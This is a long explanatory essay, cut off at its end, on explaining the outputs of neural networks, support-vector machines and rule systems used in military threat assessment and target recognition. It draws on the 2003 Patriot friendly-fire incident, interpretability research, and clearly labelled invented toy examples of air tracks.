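# Explaining neural networks, decision trees and support-vector machines in safety-critical military decisions

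## What does it mean to explain a military decision made with a model?

Armed forces use computer models to help them judge what their sensors have detected. A model is a calculation that turns measurements into an answer. For instance, it might take the speed, height and heading of an object on radar and return "missile", "aircraft" or a score between the two. People write some models by hand, as rules. Others are trained, which means a program adjusts the calculation until its answers agree with a collection of past cases. The person who has to act on an answer may well want to know why the model gave it, and so may the engineer who maintains the system or the officer who investigates a mistake. The research field that tries to explain models' answers is called explainable AI.

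The question "why a missile?" is ambiguous, though. The person asking may want to know what in the data and the calculation produced the answer, or what reasons there are to believe it. Often, they want to know whether they can rely on the system in the future.

### Warnings, images and air tracks

A nuclear-armed state that fears losing its weapons to a first strike may plan to launch them while the attacker's missiles are still in the air, so it depends on a warning system to detect those missiles in time. *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, an article from bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital technology, lists the system's inputs as radar, satellites with various sensors, and listening devices at sea that follow ships and submarines. The system reports an attack, sometimes with a recommendation, and the people who receive the report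 have a few minutes to respond. The data are poor, and much depends on quantities such as the brightness or size of a signal, which have no sharp boundary between "applies" and "does not apply". The article says that staff "can only believe what the machine delivers". That is an overstatement, since the Soviet officer who received a false report of five missiles in 1983 chose not to believe it, but he had very little time to check anything.

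Target recognition starts from satellite photographs, drone video or radar images. The output is a label for something in the image, such as "tank", usually with a score. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) reviewed the decision-support software that companies now advertise to commanders. They found computer vision among the methods offered for locating friendly and enemy forces quickly. The time available to check a label varies from a day or more for an analyst building a target list for next week to much less for a crew watching a vehicle drive towards it.

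Ranking air threats begins with tracks, the records that a sensor system keeps of individual moving objects. Any measured item in a track that a model uses, such as speed or altitude, is a feature. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarises a series of studies of how US Navy air-defence personnel rank threats. The studies identified 18 cues, of which each participant typically used between 6 and 13. The most important cue was where the aircraft had probably come from. The second was its response to identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a radio on military aircraft, called a transponder, automatically answers identification signals. The ranking produces a threat rating for each track and a list with the most threatening first. In 2003 the crew of a Patriot, the US Army's surface-to-air missile system, had about a minute to decide on one such track, and FlightGlobal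 reported that the crew was monitoring up to 50 at the time.

### Four families of model

Neural networks, support-vector machines and decision trees are all trained on labelled cases, a procedure called supervised learning. People supply past data with the right answer for each item, the program fits a calculation that connects the two, and the finished model is then applied to new data without answers (Gadepally, Goodwin and colleagues, 2019, *AI Enabling Technologies*).

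A neural network consists of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit combines the numbers it receives, weighting some more than others, and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts these weights, which may number in the millions. Neural networks dominate image recognition, including for military imagery, and they need large numbers of labels. Gadepally and colleagues cite Project Maven, an American military programme still in use in 2026, in which service members labelled data too sensitive to give to outside workers.

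A support-vector machine separates two groups of training cases with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Only the cases at the edge of the gap determine where the boundary lies. The machine classifies a new case by which side of the boundary it falls on. Researchers have tried the method on radar images of military vehicles since about 2000.

A decision tree is a flow chart of tests on single features, such as whether speed exceeds a certain value, and every path through the tests ends in an answer. Training picks both the tests and the values. It is hard to tell from public documents whether any weapon in service contains a decision tree, or whether the military uses support-vector machines outside the laboratory, because manufacturers seldom publish the type of model inside a product. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that they had no exact information about the inner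 workings of the systems they reviewed.

In a hand-written rule system, people who know the subject write the tests. Military use of these systems is much better documented. Examples include Patriot's criteria for recognising a missile and an algorithm reported by Liebhaber and Feher, which rates air tracks from 1 to 7 by comparing each cue with what an aircraft of the presumed type should show. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with those of 17 experienced air-defence personnel, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Gadepally and colleagues say that such systems are often inherently explainable and still suit fields where data are scarce and human expertise is plentiful.

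### One disputed track

The following case and all the toy models of it are invented and do not represent any real system. An air-defence radar tracks an object flying at 260 metres per second (about 505 knots) at an altitude of 4 km. The object is approaching a site that the battery has to defend, and it sends no transponder reply. The training data are six earlier tracks whose identity is certain.

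| Tracks | Speed (m/s) | Altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Three aircraft | 180, 210, 240 | low |
| Three missiles | 250, 290, 310 | low |
| The disputed track | 260 | 4 km |

On speed alone, the object belongs with the missiles, because it is 20 m/s faster than the fastest aircraft in the set and 10 m/s faster than the slowest missile. But nothing in the set flew at 4 km. With only six cases, a reader can follow every calculation by hand. Real training sets are far larger, but they also have regions with no cases.

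The simplest model one could make from this table classifies every track above 245 m/s (the midpoint between 240 and 250) as a missile, including the disputed one.

### Cause, grounds and forecast

The model gave that output because it compared the speed, 260, with 245. It used no other input, not even the altitude, the course or the silent transponder, which any human officer would mention. The word *explanation* is best used only for an account of what made a model give its output. An explanation is *faithful* when it matches what the model computes. An account that cited the silent transponder would be unfaithful here, however sensible it sounded to the crew.

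A *justification* consists of grounds for believing that the output, or the rule behind it, is right. The explanation just given contains none. Although it is perfectly faithful, it doesn't show whether 245 is a good place to divide missiles from aircraft, or whether a line that comes from low-flying tracks applies to an object at 4 km. Settling these questions requires looking outside the model, at flight physics or at intelligence about which missiles the enemy owns.

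*Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) gives an example of how far outside the model one may have to look to explain a decision. Software that monitors a public marketplace through street cameras flags an outbreak of violent movement. Recent audio from the same place contains rhythmic chanting, and a person who knows the region recognises a harmless ritual dance. An explanation of the software's alarm could correctly cite the movements that triggered it, but the grounds for dismissing the alarm came from that person's knowledge of local custom.

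*Prediction* means knowing what the system will do with new cases. The toy model's rule is simple enough that anyone who knows it can predict that the model will classify a missile at 240 m/s as an aircraft, and an airliner cruising at 250 m/s and 11 km as a missile. Not every explanation allows such predictions. "The speed mattered most" is a true statement about the output, but nobody could work out from it how the model would classify an object at 240 m/s. Prediction is also possible without an explanation, since an engineer who runs a system on thousands of test tracks can learn a good deal about what it does without learning how it works.

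Writers on the subject often conflate these. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) defines an explanation as information about the "cause and reason" for an output, which combines two demands. Preece and Cerutti separate three layers. Traceability ties an account to the internal states of the model, justification is meant to show that the system "did the *right* thing", and assurance is meant to show that it "does the right thing" in general, with reference to policy. This division is close to the one used here, but its justification layer is weak. That layer consists of after-the-fact representations of how input features relate to outputs, which may make an output intelligible without giving anyone grounds to believe it.

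On the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings, explains why Patriot mistook the aircraft for a hostile missile. The system identified such missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The Tornado's profile met the criteria as it began its descent, and it sent no IFF reply, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display.

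No justification was available. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles (weapons that home in on a radar's own signal) in existence worldwide. The Board thought the known threat from Iraq called for much tighter criteria. As for prediction, the Board thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, if the crew had held fire. That may have been the most useful fact about the system for a crew with one minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats, with little attention to false alarms.

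The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance across the whole campaign. It found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had been trained to trust the software. It judged that this design would suit heavy missile attacks, but the campaign involved nine ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000 sorties by coalition aircraft. A rule may therefore be reasonable in one war and not in the next, even though its explanation hasn't changed.

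### Who asks for what

Tomsett and colleagues argue that anyone who asks whether a system is interpretable should also ask "to whom". One of their scenarios is an operation to kill or capture a target with the help of a recognition system. The armed forces and their contractors built the system, military analysts operate it, a mission commander gives the order, and a tribunal may examine the order afterwards.

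The operator needs an explanation quickly, mainly to check the inputs. If the model classified the disputed track as a missile because of its speed, the operator needs to know whether the speed reading is correct. Liebhaber and Feher designed a display for this purpose that lists the cues behind a threat rating in order of importance, with the raw value of each and a bar showing how far that value pushed the rating up or down. They insist that the explanation be faithful, meaning that the list must contain the same cues that the algorithm uses. The officers they consulted also preferred "High", "Medium" and "Low" to a number, because they thought a number would imply more precision than a threat rating can have.

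A commander needs a justification for the decision first. Tomsett and colleagues doubt that a system's internal workings matter much to someone who makes decisions without operating it. In their scenario, the order to engage is judged by mission success, casualties and collateral damage, none of which a label such as "missile" covers. For the disputed track, a commander would want to know whether a friendly aircraft is due back along that route. The Patriot crew in Kuwait could not easily find this out because its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and it reached its battalion headquarters by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The Board in the Ministry of Defence summary thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

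Engineers have to know how the system will behave after it leaves the test range, and if it misbehaves, they need an explanation good enough to help them repair it. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that learned to find flooded buildings in overhead pictures of Houston. It may do badly on pictures of Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Engineers could not have foreseen this problem from a satisfying explanation of one correct answer in Houston.

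Before a weapon enters service, a legal reviewer judges whether its use would be lawful. The reviewer, too, mostly needs predictions about whole classes of cases, along with a justification for the values that decide them. For the toy model, the reviewer needs to know what happens to airliners in general, and an explanation of a single track hardly helps with that.

An accident investigator needs to know exactly what produced a particular past output. According to Tomsett and colleagues, the system must either have stored its decisions with their explanations or be able to regenerate them exactly as they would have been at the time. It must also respond to "what if" tests as it would have responded then. They warn that this may take a lot of resources for a model that keeps updating itself in service. Investigators of older systems can also lack the records they need. The Defense Science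 Board remarked that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot. Investigators also ask for justification, as the RAF's Board did when it asked not only what the criteria were but whether anyone should have set them so broadly.

Tomsett and colleagues note that the enemy also wants an explanation, to learn how to escape detection. A missile designer who knew of the 245 m/s rule would build a missile that flies at 240 m/s.

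Preece and Cerutti propose putting all three layers in a single package, from which each recipient takes the part that fits their job. This seems a reasonable way to organise the material, but it assumes that a person could read the bottom layer, which the upper layers link back to and rely on. That layer is one comparison between two numbers for the speed rule, but it may be several million multiplications for a neural network.

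## Why does a neural network's calculation not amount to a reason?

A neural network computes its output by ordinary arithmetic, and anyone who has the network can print out every step. For a radar image labelled "tank", the printout would be a faithful explanation because it would be the calculation itself. But it would be useless to nearly everyone who might ask for a reason, partly because of its length. There is also a deeper problem, which exists even in a network with only two units in the middle.

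### A network worked by hand

The network below, like the track it classifies, is invented and represents no real system. Its weights are round numbers chosen to keep the sums short, not learned through training. The inputs are the speed *a* in hundreds of metres per second and the altitude *b* in kilometres, so the disputed track has *a* = 2.6 and *b* = 4. Two hidden units (so called because their values are neither inputs nor outputs) each combine the inputs and replace any negative result with zero.

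| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit, h1 | max(0, 2a − b) = max(0, 5.2 − 4) | 1.2 |
| Second hidden unit, h2 | max(0, b − a) = max(0, 4 − 2.6) | 1.4 |
| Score | 1.5 h1 − h2 + 0.2 = 1.8 − 1.4 + 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Output | 1 / (1 + e^−0.6) | 0.65 |

The last step is the logistic function, which maps any score to a value between 0 and 1. An output above 0.5 counts as "threat", so the network classifies the disputed track as a threat. Anyone with a calculator can check this. But the table doesn't show why the first unit should double the speed, or why the second should count against a threat. Some tools divide the 0.6 between speed and altitude, but they don't explain why the weights have those values.

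The first unit is large when an object is fast for its height, and the second when it is high for its speed, so a reader could say that the network treats fast, low objects as threats. An air-defence officer might give the same reason. The slowest of the three known aircraft flew at 180 m/s. If "low" in the table of six tracks means 1 km, the first unit gives 2.6 for this aircraft, the second gives 0, the score is 4.1 and the output is 0.98. The network therefore rates a known aircraft as a clearer threat than the disputed track, and it does the same with the other two. The arithmetic is as easy to check as before, but checking it does not reveal the error. Only the identity of the aircraft, which comes from outside the network, shows that the weights are bad.

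A trained network would be unlikely to make this mistake on its training cases, because training consists of removing such mistakes. *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (AlRegib and Prabhushankar, 2022) describes the usual procedure. The program computes a penalty for a wrong answer, works out how a slight change in each weight would affect it, and moves every weight in the direction that lowers the penalty.

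Suppose the disputed track was an airliner, so the right output was 0. The standard penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. With this penalty and a step size of 0.1, one round of training moves the weight on h1 from 1.5 to 1.42, the weight on h2 from −1 to −1.09 and the constant from 0.2 to 0.14. Even if the program leaves the earlier weights unchanged, the output for the same track falls from 0.65 to 0.58. The label was the only new information used in this correction. Somebody knew that the object was an airliner, perhaps from a flight plan, but the formula does not include how they knew.

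### What changes with millions of weights

A network that recognises vehicles in radar images receives a grid of brightness values rather than measurements such as speed and altitude. A 128 by 128 grid, a common size in research, has 16,384 values, and none means much by itself. A commander couldn't use the fact that pixel 9,041 was bright. During training, the network has to build its own substitutes for features such as length, wheels or a turret from these values. AlRegib and Prabhushankar contrast this with decision trees, whose designers give them separate features that already have a meaning. A neural network learns its features and the interactions between them at the same time, which makes the two hard to separate afterwards.

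Most papers use "feature" for these internal products as well as for measured inputs, so *pattern* is a clearer word. A pattern is rarely confined to a single unit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to read networks' internals, traces this observation to Geoffrey Hinton, who showed in 1986 that a network can learn to represent a concept through the joint activity of many units. This is called a distributed representation. A single unit may also take part in several unrelated patterns. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, known as superposition, which is that a network that has to represent more concepts than it has units must "smear" each concept across several of them.

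In an invented example with two units and three patterns, wheels add 1 to the first unit, caterpillar treads add 1 to the second, and a gun barrel adds 1 to both. A lorry then produces the pair (1, 0), a bulldozer (0, 1) and a tank (1, 2). The later layers can tell these vehicles apart, although no unit stands for "barrel". An engineer who looks only at the first unit and reads 1 can't tell whether that means wheels or a barrel. An unarmed half-track, which has both wheels and treads, produces (1, 1), the same pair as a barrel alone. Since half-tracks are rare, training would hardly ever penalise the arrangement for this overlap.

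A vehicle's radar image is largely made up of scattering centres, the spots that reflect most strongly. According to *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025), the components that belong to different scattering centres are often coupled in a network's internal values, and attempts to separate them can go wrong. The paper also notes that giving the network interpretable inputs does not solve the problem, because its intermediate values remain uninterpretable.

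Even when a network is small enough to read in full, its calculation does not amount to a reason. The two-unit network takes a minute to read, but the reader still doesn't know what the hidden units measure and has no grounds for thinking the weights correct. Large networks add a separate problem of size. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, and AlRegib and Prabhushankar call it impractical to go through them all. At one weight per second, it would take about 5,500 years. Better tools can ease that problem, and research on the inside of networks may one day show what the hidden units measure. But checking whether the weights are correct requires evidence about missiles and aircraft, which reading the weights can't provide.

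### Right labels, wrong grounds

Training penalises only wrong labels, so a network can do well by using anything in the data that is correlated with the right label. For over 25 years, the main benchmark for recognising vehicles by radar has been MSTAR, a public collection of images of ten military vehicle types. Networks now label about 99% of its test images correctly. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the middle of every image, removing the vehicle and leaving only a frame 16 pixels wide. A network trained on these frames still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

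That network was given only the ground. Its result shows that the ground can be used to identify the vehicle in this collection, but not whether a network that is also given the vehicle uses the ground. An earlier experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya cites, tested this more directly. Their classifier was right 98% of the time. When they removed the background, its accuracy fell to 33%, almost as low as when they masked the vehicle (27%). Some of this fall may be due to the blanking itself, since a vehicle on an empty background is unlike anything in the training data.

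Shaya's own test of whether networks actually rely on the background used ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection with 40 civilian vehicle types. The networks were trained on two simple scenes and tested on three cluttered ones. The first network, which used whole images, was 96.8% accurate on fresh images from the training scenes and 22.8% accurate on the new scenes. A second network, trained and tested on the vehicle alone, reached 30.8% on the new scenes. So the background did mislead the first network, but it accounts for only a small part of the drop in accuracy. What the second network learned about the vehicles themselves didn't carry over well either.

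In another experiment the misleading cue was the radar's downward viewing angle. Thirty vehicle types had training images from two angles 45 degrees apart, and ten types had images from only one of those angles. When Shaya tested these ten on images from the angle missing from their training data, the network got 9.0% right and assigned 89.5% of the images to one of the thirty other types. Accuracy had been better, at 22.4%, when no type had training images from that angle. Shaya's interpretation is that the network had learned to treat the appearance of images from that angle as a sign of vehicle type. That inference was sound on the training data, because every training image from that angle showed one of the thirty types. The result is nasty for users, because the network does well on the thirty types and gives no sign that it is failing on the other ten.

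Shaya is the sole author of this preprint, and most of the results come from one network design. However, each result is an average of three training runs, and the code is public. The dependence on background in MSTAR has been known since 2004.

### Equal scores, different networks

Even a high test score may not rule such things out, as the six invented tracks show. Suppose again that all six flew at 1 km, and take two networks even simpler than the first, with no hidden units. One computes the score 10(a − 2.45), and the other computes 10(a − 2.45) − (b − 1). At 1 km, b − 1 is zero, so the two networks give identical outputs for all six tracks and classify every one correctly. For the disputed track at 4 km, the first network has a score of 1.5 and an output of 0.82, which means "threat", while the second has a score of −1.5 and an output of 0.18. More test tracks would not help to choose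 between the networks if those tracks also flew at 1 km.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on test data of the same kind as the training data. They distinguish this from the more familiar problem of a misleading cue in the data, which would not by itself explain why two networks with identical training often fail in different ways.

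Researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights. On ordinary test photographs, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

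When compared in pairs, the copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary photographs and on 51% of a second set of images, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings. The second set contains fewer kinds of object. For those kinds alone, the copies disagreed on 25% of ordinary photographs, so the fairer comparison is between 25% and 51%. Copies of a larger network trained on far more data disagreed less often, but their disagreement still rose from 9% to 25%.

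A medical case from the same work comes closer to a change of sensor. Researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina, again varying only the random starting point. The copies' accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the copies were also compared for calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match how often the disease is present. Their calibration was almost identical for each of four familiar types of camera but clearly differed for the unfamiliar one. An armed force that fits a new radar to an old classifier is in much the same position as a clinic that uses the model with an unfamiliar camera.

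Shaya's radar results are weak evidence of the same thing. Two networks of different design scored 90.8% and 91.3% on the standard test of ATRNet-STAR. On the scene-change test the first led 22.8% to 16.8%, but in ATRNet-STAR's official results the second led 19.5% to 16.5%. Shaya concludes that the ranking depends on the details of training.

If copies of the network trained with different random seeds disagree about the disputed track, a true answer to the question "why a threat?" has to include the seed. The seed helps explain the output, but it can't be part of a justification for it. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for each behaviour that the application requires, and add that a model with the right behaviour need not score worse on the ordinary test. But someone has to think of the relevant condition in advance, such as a new camera or a missile at 4 km.

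### How much of the inside can anyone read?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out what a trained network computes by examining and changing its internal values. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the first network's internal values as a combination of a few patterns from a long list.

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a sparse autoencoder to a classifier that sorts photographs of aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. Just before its final step, the classifier represents each of 49 regions of the photograph with 768 numbers. The autoencoder converts those into 8,192 numbers and then back into 768. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the average size of the 8,192 numbers. The penalty pushes most of them towards zero,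 so that few patterns are used to represent each region. The reconstruction kept 99.8% of the variation in the original values.

Many patterns were recognisable. One responded mainly to the struts between a biplane's wings, another to the rear landing gear of the Boeing 737. But none of the eight that Sharma studied in detail responded to only one feature. The landing-gear pattern, for example, also responded to engines. To test whether the patterns mattered, Sharma blurred the part of the photograph where a pattern was strongest, along with its surroundings. The classifier changed its answer in 22.0% of cases, compared with 4.5% when Sharma blurred a random part. When Sharma left the photograph alone and switched off the pattern inside the network, the answer never changed for any of the eight.

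The patterns showed fairly well where the evidence was, but "because of the landing gear" would have been a poor explanation of the output. Sharma suspects that the evidence is spread over several patterns. If so, switching them off one at a time would understate their combined effect. The study covers one network and eight patterns chosen by hand.

The most ambitious work so far concerns language models. Ameisen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, built a replacement model that substitutes a large set of more readable patterns for some of the original units. For a given text, they then graph how the patterns influence each other and lead to the next word. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital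 of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph showed a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a more direct one. When the researchers replaced the Texas patterns in the original model with those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

This is much better evidence than a plausible story, because the researchers predicted what an intervention would do and then carried it out on the original. It is also better than asking the model, which can write out reasons for its answers that may not match its calculation. But the authors are frank about how far the method reaches:

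- In a small test model, the replacement predicted the same next word as the original in 50% of cases. This counts only words that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, to leave out the easy ones.
- For individual texts, Ameisen and colleagues close the remaining gap with correction terms, which nobody can interpret.
- The full graphs are too large to read. Pruning leaves about a tenth of the nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour explained, and the result may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.
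- Lindsey and colleagues got "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the texts they tried, and even then found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

The 50% measures agreement between two models, and the quarter is the researchers' own estimate of how often they were satisfied. None of these figures measures how much of a model's behaviour anyone understands. Barez and colleagues report that the field has no accepted standard for such measurements. They also warn against relying on replacement models for reassurance. Two networks can give the same output by different means, so the original can contain a dangerous mechanism that the replacement lacks. For example, if an inspector found no sign that a readable copy of a tank classifier relied on the background, the original might still rely on it.

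It is uncertain how much of this applies to military sensors. Barez and colleagues say that most of the methods were developed for language models, and that large studies of modern convolutional networks, a standard design for images, "remain limited". Work on radar or sonar classifiers may exist, but the closest clear example is Sharma's, which used ordinary photographs, mostly of civil aircraft. Shaya did find something important about radar classifiers, but by using controls rather than by examining a network's internal workings.

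### Could such a network ever be fully explained?

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that for some decisions no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. An exact account of a network's decision is just a copy of the network, which doesn't help anyone understand the decision. Anything shorter leaves out factors that contributed. If a bank's network weighs a hundred facts about a loan applicant and the explanation mentions two, the other 98 still played a part, and the decision might have been different without them. He supports this with the result that no compression method can shorten every message without losing information, because there are more messages of a given length than there are shorter ones. He concludes that some decisions have no complete explanation shorter than the model itself.

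The compression result is correct, but it doesn't show that any particular network is one of the incompressible cases. Networks trained on photographs or radar images contain regularities, which make compression possible. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, found that a small part of a language model's network, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce the model's most probable next words. This is only an approximation, and the small part may not be readable. Still, it suggests that a good account of a single output could be much shorter than the model. Yampolskiy's argument is also mainly about superintelligent systems that act without restriction in new situations. He accepts that simple systems with a narrow task are explainable and places others on a spectrum in between, where a target classifier presumably belongs.

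Yampolskiy's standard of complete accuracy is stricter than most people asking for a reason would need. An engineer who asks whether a classifier relies on the ground around a tank can get a useful answer without accounting for every weight. A complete explanation could also leave the main question unanswered. For example, the two-unit network fully meets the standard and still rates an aircraft at 180 m/s as a near-certain threat.

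Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, are nearly as pessimistic about full explanation but draw a milder conclusion. They argue that even a perfect theory of cancer would consist of mathematics that most doctors could not read. They suggest that a system may not need an explanation in plain language if its error rate on new cases is acceptable, and compare this to nuclear power stations, whose physics the responsible politicians don't understand. The comparison is too generous to neural networks, because engineers do understand the physics of a power station and can work out what it will do under conditions it has never met. A classifier's error rate on one set of scenes may be a very poor guide to its error rate on the next, as the fall from 96.8% to 22.8% shows. Their advice to look for partial insight, and to use a simpler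 model where it works as well, is easier to accept.

Barez and colleagues also think that partial understanding may be enough for general AI services if there are safeguards that don't depend on it, and they worry that waiting for complete understanding would delay useful services. But they make an exception for high-stakes domains, which surely include decisions to fire at an air track.

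## Why does a support-vector machine's formula not amount to a reason?

A support-vector machine has only one solution for a given set of training cases and settings, as Cortes and Vapnik (1995) point out in *Support-Vector Networks*. Two copies of a neural network, by contrast, can disagree because their training started from different random numbers. The support-vector machine's formula also shows which training cases determined the answer. In the smallest examples, a reader can work through the formula by hand and get a faithful explanation of the disputed track's label. But the formula gives no grounds for thinking the label is right, and in most practical uses it is too long and abstract to read.

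### The widest gap between six speeds

Any dividing line between 240 and 250 m/s separates the three known aircraft from the three known missiles. The support-vector machine is trained to find the line with the widest gap around it. It uses a score f(x) = wx + b, where x is the speed, and the score must be at least 1 for every missile and at most −1 for every aircraft. The score rises from −1 to 1 over a distance of 2/w, called the margin, so the smallest w that meets these conditions gives the widest margin.

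The slowest missile requires 250w + b ≥ 1, and the fastest aircraft requires 240w + b ≤ −1. Subtracting one from the other leaves 10w ≥ 2, so the smallest possible w is 0.2, and b must then be −49:

f(x) = 0.2x − 49

The score is zero at 245 m/s. The disputed track, at 260 m/s, scores 3, which means "missile".

The slope w can also be written as a sum over the training tracks of each speed times a multiplier α, with missiles counted as positive and aircraft as negative. Four of the six tracks have multipliers of zero. The other two, at 240 and 250, are the support vectors. The multipliers for missiles and aircraft must have equal sums, so these two tracks have the same α, and 250α − 240α = 0.2 gives α = 0.02. The fastest missile could have flown at 600 m/s without changing the formula, but removing either support vector would move the line.

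So the full explanation of the output is that 260 lies on the missile side of a line halfway between the fastest known aircraft, at 240, and the slowest known missile, at 250. Emmert-Streib and colleagues class support-vector machines as black boxes, along with deep networks, but that is too sweeping for a machine like this one. Like the simple speed rule, however, it has no justification, since 240 and 250 are only the extremes in a sample of six.

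Cortes and Vapnik give a general argument for trusting the method. If a machine separates the training cases without error, the probability of an error on a new case is, on average, no higher than the share of training cases that are support vectors. For the toy machine, that share is two out of six, or a third. The argument predicts only an error rate, and it assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, which may well not be true of a track at 4 km.

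### From multiplication to resemblance

The general formula is a weighted sum over the stored cases:

f(x) = α₁y₁K(x₁, x) + … + αₙyₙK(xₙ, x) + b

Here x is the new case and x₁ to xₙ are the training cases. Each y is +1 for a missile and −1 for an aircraft, each α is a multiplier, and b is a constant. K is the kernel, a formula that measures how similar two cases are. A positive total means "missile". In the machine above, K is plain multiplication. For a new case at 260, the missile at 250 adds 0.02 × 250 × 260 = 1,300, the aircraft at 240 subtracts 1,248, and the constant of −49 brings the total to 3.

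Multiplication can produce only straight boundaries. For curved ones, engineers often use a Gaussian kernel:

K(x, z) = exp(−(x − z)² / 2σ²)

The kernel equals 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as the difference between them grows, at a rate set by the width σ. With a width of 10 m/s, the disputed track has a similarity of 0.61 to the missile at 250 m/s and 0.14 to the aircraft at 240 m/s. Changing the kernel means refitting the multipliers, which gives the following result for the same invented tracks.

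| Stored track | Multiplier with plain multiplication | Multiplier with Gaussian kernel | Similarity to disputed track | Contribution to its Gaussian score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 180 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Aircraft, 210 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Aircraft, 240 | 0.02 | 2.50 | 0.14 | −0.34 |
| Missile, 250 | 0.02 | 2.55 | 0.61 | +1.55 |
| Missile, 290 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.01 | +0.01 |
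| Missile, 310 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The constant is now −0.04, so the track scores 1.18 and is still classified as a "missile". But all six tracks are now support vectors, and the bound on the error rate has risen to 100%, which makes it useless.

The new formula also gives some odd answers. An object at 400 m/s is so far from every stored track that all the similarities are practically zero, so only the constant remains and the machine classifies the object as an aircraft. It does the same with everything faster than about 335 m/s, although nothing in the six tracks suggests that very fast objects are harmless.

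Adding altitude makes the problem worse. Suppose again that all six tracks flew at 1 km, and that altitude has its own width in the kernel. The multipliers stay the same because the training tracks don't differ in altitude. The disputed track scores 0.70 with an altitude width of 3 km and is classified as a missile, but with a width of 1 km it scores −0.02 and is classified as an aircraft. The training data provide no basis for choosing between these widths.

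### Stored cases as reasons

With a Gaussian kernel, the machine labels a new case a missile because the case resembles certain stored missiles more than certain stored aircraft. People also reason from precedent, and *Explaining Support Vector Machines* (Van Belle, Van Calster and colleagues, 2016) compares this kind of explanation to a doctor's decision based on earlier patients. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a review of the field, describes a method that lists the most influential support vectors for a single output. For the disputed track, the list would begin with the missile at 250, and an analyst could look up what that missile was.

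That missile is the slowest on record, however, so it is a poor example of a missile. The method typically stores such cases because support vectors lie close to the boundary, as Martens, Huysmans and colleagues (2008) note in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*. They also mention a related technique, the relevance vector machine, whose stored cases lie farther from the boundary and look more like typical members of their group.

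There may also be too many stored cases to read. Cortes and Vapnik say that support vectors can make up as little as 3% of the training cases in a real problem. Even at that rate, a machine trained on 10,000 radar images would store 300 of them. The number grows when the groups overlap, because training then allows some cases inside the gap or on the wrong side of it, at a penalty the engineer sets, and each of those cases also becomes a support vector. A score can therefore be the sum of hundreds of small contributions in both directions, and a list of the top five would leave most of them out.

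It is also hard to say what the resemblance consists of. Applying a suitable kernel is equivalent to multiplication in another space, usually with many more dimensions, where the boundary is flat and the machine finds the widest gap. Cortes and Vapnik estimate that a boundary described by a polynomial of degree 4 or 5 in 200 inputs may need a billion dimensions. The Gaussian kernel needs infinitely many. The method is practical because the computer uses the kernel to calculate the products directly, without working in this space. But although it is easy to see why 245 is halfway between 240 and 250, nobody can picture the same gap in infinitely many dimensions or say what it has to do with missiles.

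The width usually comes from a search. Van Belle and colleagues tried ten widths, each with ten values of the penalty for errors, and kept the combination that did best on held-back parts of the training data. This is good practice, but it means that part of the answer to "why a missile?" is "because this width did best in the search".

### Distances and probabilities

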